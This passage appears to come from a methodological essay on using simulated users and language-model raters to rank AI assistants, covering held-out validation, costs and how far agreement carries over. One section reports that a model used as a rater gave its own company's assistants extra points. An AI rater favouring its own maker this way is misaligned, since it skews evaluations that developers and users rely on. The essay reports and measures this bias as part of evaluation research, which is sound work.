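The remedy is to keep the assistants used for choosing a simulator separate from those used to report its agreement. Nine are too few for a simple split, but an evaluator can rotate them:

1. Set aside two of the nine assistants.
2. Choose the simulator that agrees best with people on the other seven.
3. Check whether it puts the two held-out assistants in the same order as people do.
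4. Repeat this for all 36 pairs and report the share ordered correctly.

This tests the whole procedure, including the choice of simulator, and needs no new human ratings. Different rounds may choose different simulators, which would show how unstable the choice is. No profile should come from a conversation with a held-out assistant. Holding out all of one company's assistants together would be a harder test, and closer to a developer evaluating a model from a new company.

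### The case for using a simulator

A validated simulator can save a lot of money. The most expensive of the eleven simulators cost less than 3% as much per conversation as people did. Testing 18 assistants, each on 50 problems and 51 documents, would cost about $170 with the best profiles and $10,800 with people.

Validating the simulator also costs money. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on human annotation and $50,000 on calls to language models across all their experiments, much of which another developer wouldn't have to repeat. Simulated users would save nearly $590 per assistant over the two tasks, which would recover the cost of the human annotation after about 17 assistants.

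Simulated users also allow comparisons that are hard to arrange with people. Dou and colleagues gave all 18 assistants the same problems, topics and user profiles, so no assistant could score higher because it got easier problems or more patient users. A simulated student can start as the same beginner with each assistant, which a person can't do after learning to solve the problem.

A developer can also run the same test again next year, or after every change to an assistant. This makes simulators especially useful for catching sudden drops in quality. Repeat tests aren't identical, because the simulated user's messages vary between runs and a provider may withdraw the model that writes them. Raters' scores vary as well. When Bodhwani and colleagues had a rater score 48 conversations three times, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92. The rankings from five runs of a GPT-based rater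 correlated less well, at 0.74 on average and 0.52 at worst.

### From nine assistants to eighteen

Dou and colleagues validated their simulators on nine assistants from 2024 and then ranked 18, including GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than half of the 18 had no human ratings. GPT-5 ranked first overall, with the highest tutoring and document ratings (8.89 and 8.96), and tied for the highest share of correct answers (90%).

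The interaction ratings in document writing support very little of this ranking. Of the 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10, and Phi-3 medium scored 5.57. People had also rated Phi-3 medium far below the others, so the validation supports the 17 comparisons that include it. The other 136 pairs differ by 0.28 points or less. The human study gives no reason to trust gaps that small, because the simulators did not reproduce people's ranking of the stronger assistants.

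More simulated conversations could show that Claude 4.1 Opus consistently scores higher (9.10) than GPT-4o mini (8.98) when Gemini 2.0 Flash plays the user, but not that people would prefer Claude. These small differences have little effect on the overall ranking, which averages z-scores for the four measures. This is because Phi-3 medium's low score inflates the standard deviation so much that the whole range from 8.82 to 9.10 is only about a third of a standard deviation.

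The tutoring ratings are more informative. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 medium scored 6.48 and 6.35, more than a point below every other assistant, and the validation showed that simulators can detect differences of that size. But 13 of the 18 assistants scored between 8.36 and 8.89, and GPT-5 led GPT-4.1 by only 0.02.

The new assistants also differ from those in the validation:

- **Quality.** The newer models may be better tutors than any that people rated. A simulated student based on GPT-4o, scored by a GPT-4o rater, might not register improvements that real students would notice.
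- **Company.** The nine original assistants included none from Google. In the larger test, simulated students reached the right answer only 48% to 58% of the time with the three Gemini models, compared with 84% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini may be a worse tutor, or the simulated student may respond badly to its style.
- **Favoritism.** The three highest tutoring ratings went to OpenAI models, and an OpenAI model played the student and scored the conversations. People had also rated GPT-4o highest among the original nine, so the result may be correct, but no human ratings exist for GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 to confirm it.

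A model used as a rater can favor its own company's assistants. In GAUGE, Bodhwani and colleagues compared the scores that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave to the same conversations. Opus 4.8 gave Claude assistants an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to its scores for other companies' assistants. The two raters' overall rankings still correlated at 0.92, because the pool contained much larger differences between assistants. Among the 13 closely rated tutors, a bias of even a tenth of a point could change the order.

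Dou and colleagues ran every assistant with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the ranking may not apply to the same models when they reason at length.

### Whether agreement carries over

Changing the model that plays the user sometimes leaves the ranking of assistants intact. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested four assistants that offer help without being asked. With Claude playing the user, the simulated user accepted 49.5% of the Claude assistant's proposals, compared with about 80% when GPT-5 mini or a Qwen model played the user. The four assistants ranked in the same order with all three simulators, but this doesn't show that real people would rank them that way.

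A simulator chosen with one assistant may also be a good choice for another. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues ranked simulators by how closely they resembled people. When they changed the assistant and retested a group of the simulators, the order was largely the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o stayed at the top of that group, and GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed near the bottom.

The best evidence for SimulatorArena's method comes from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. Zhou and colleagues tested the method with different tasks, different assistants and a different model playing the user, and it came first for ranking agreement. However, its Kendall's τ of 0.67 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.88, and the estimate may be slightly too high because it is the best of six results.

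GAUGE gives two examples of agreement that didn't hold for new personalities or assistants. The simulated customers had six personalities, such as impatient, anxious and skeptical. Bodhwani and colleagues used human ratings to correct for each personality's effect on the scores, which raised the correlation with task success from 0.71 to 0.80. When they tested the correction on personalities they hadn't used to estimate it, the correlation fell to 0.68, lower than with no correction. Combining four raters was no better than using the best single one, and did worse on held-out assistants.

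The other example is a free check that records only whether a conversation reached its normal end. Across 12 versions of one assistant, four of them deliberately damaged, the check had a correlation of 0.87 with task success, compared with 0.80 for a paid language-model rater. Across 25 configurations from six companies, the check's correlation was only 0.51, while the rater's was 0.94. The deliberate damage had mostly cut conversations short, but conversations cut short made up only 3.5% of failures among the 25 configurations. A developer who had validated the check on the 12 versions would have chosen the worse method for the 25 configurations.

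Bodhwani and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the cheaper scores against task outcomes again whenever the simulator, the rater or the pool of assistants changes, and whenever the candidates are nearly equal. Between checks, developers can use those scores for the kinds of comparison that the last check supported.

For assistants whose quality depends on people's opinions, the repeated check needs new human ratings, but not for all 18 assistants. A developer could use simulated users to discard the clearly weak ones, then ask people to compare the few that remain. The human study should also include one or two assistants from the original validation. Otherwise, if a new assistant gets higher ratings, the developer can't tell whether the assistant is better or the new participants rate more generously.
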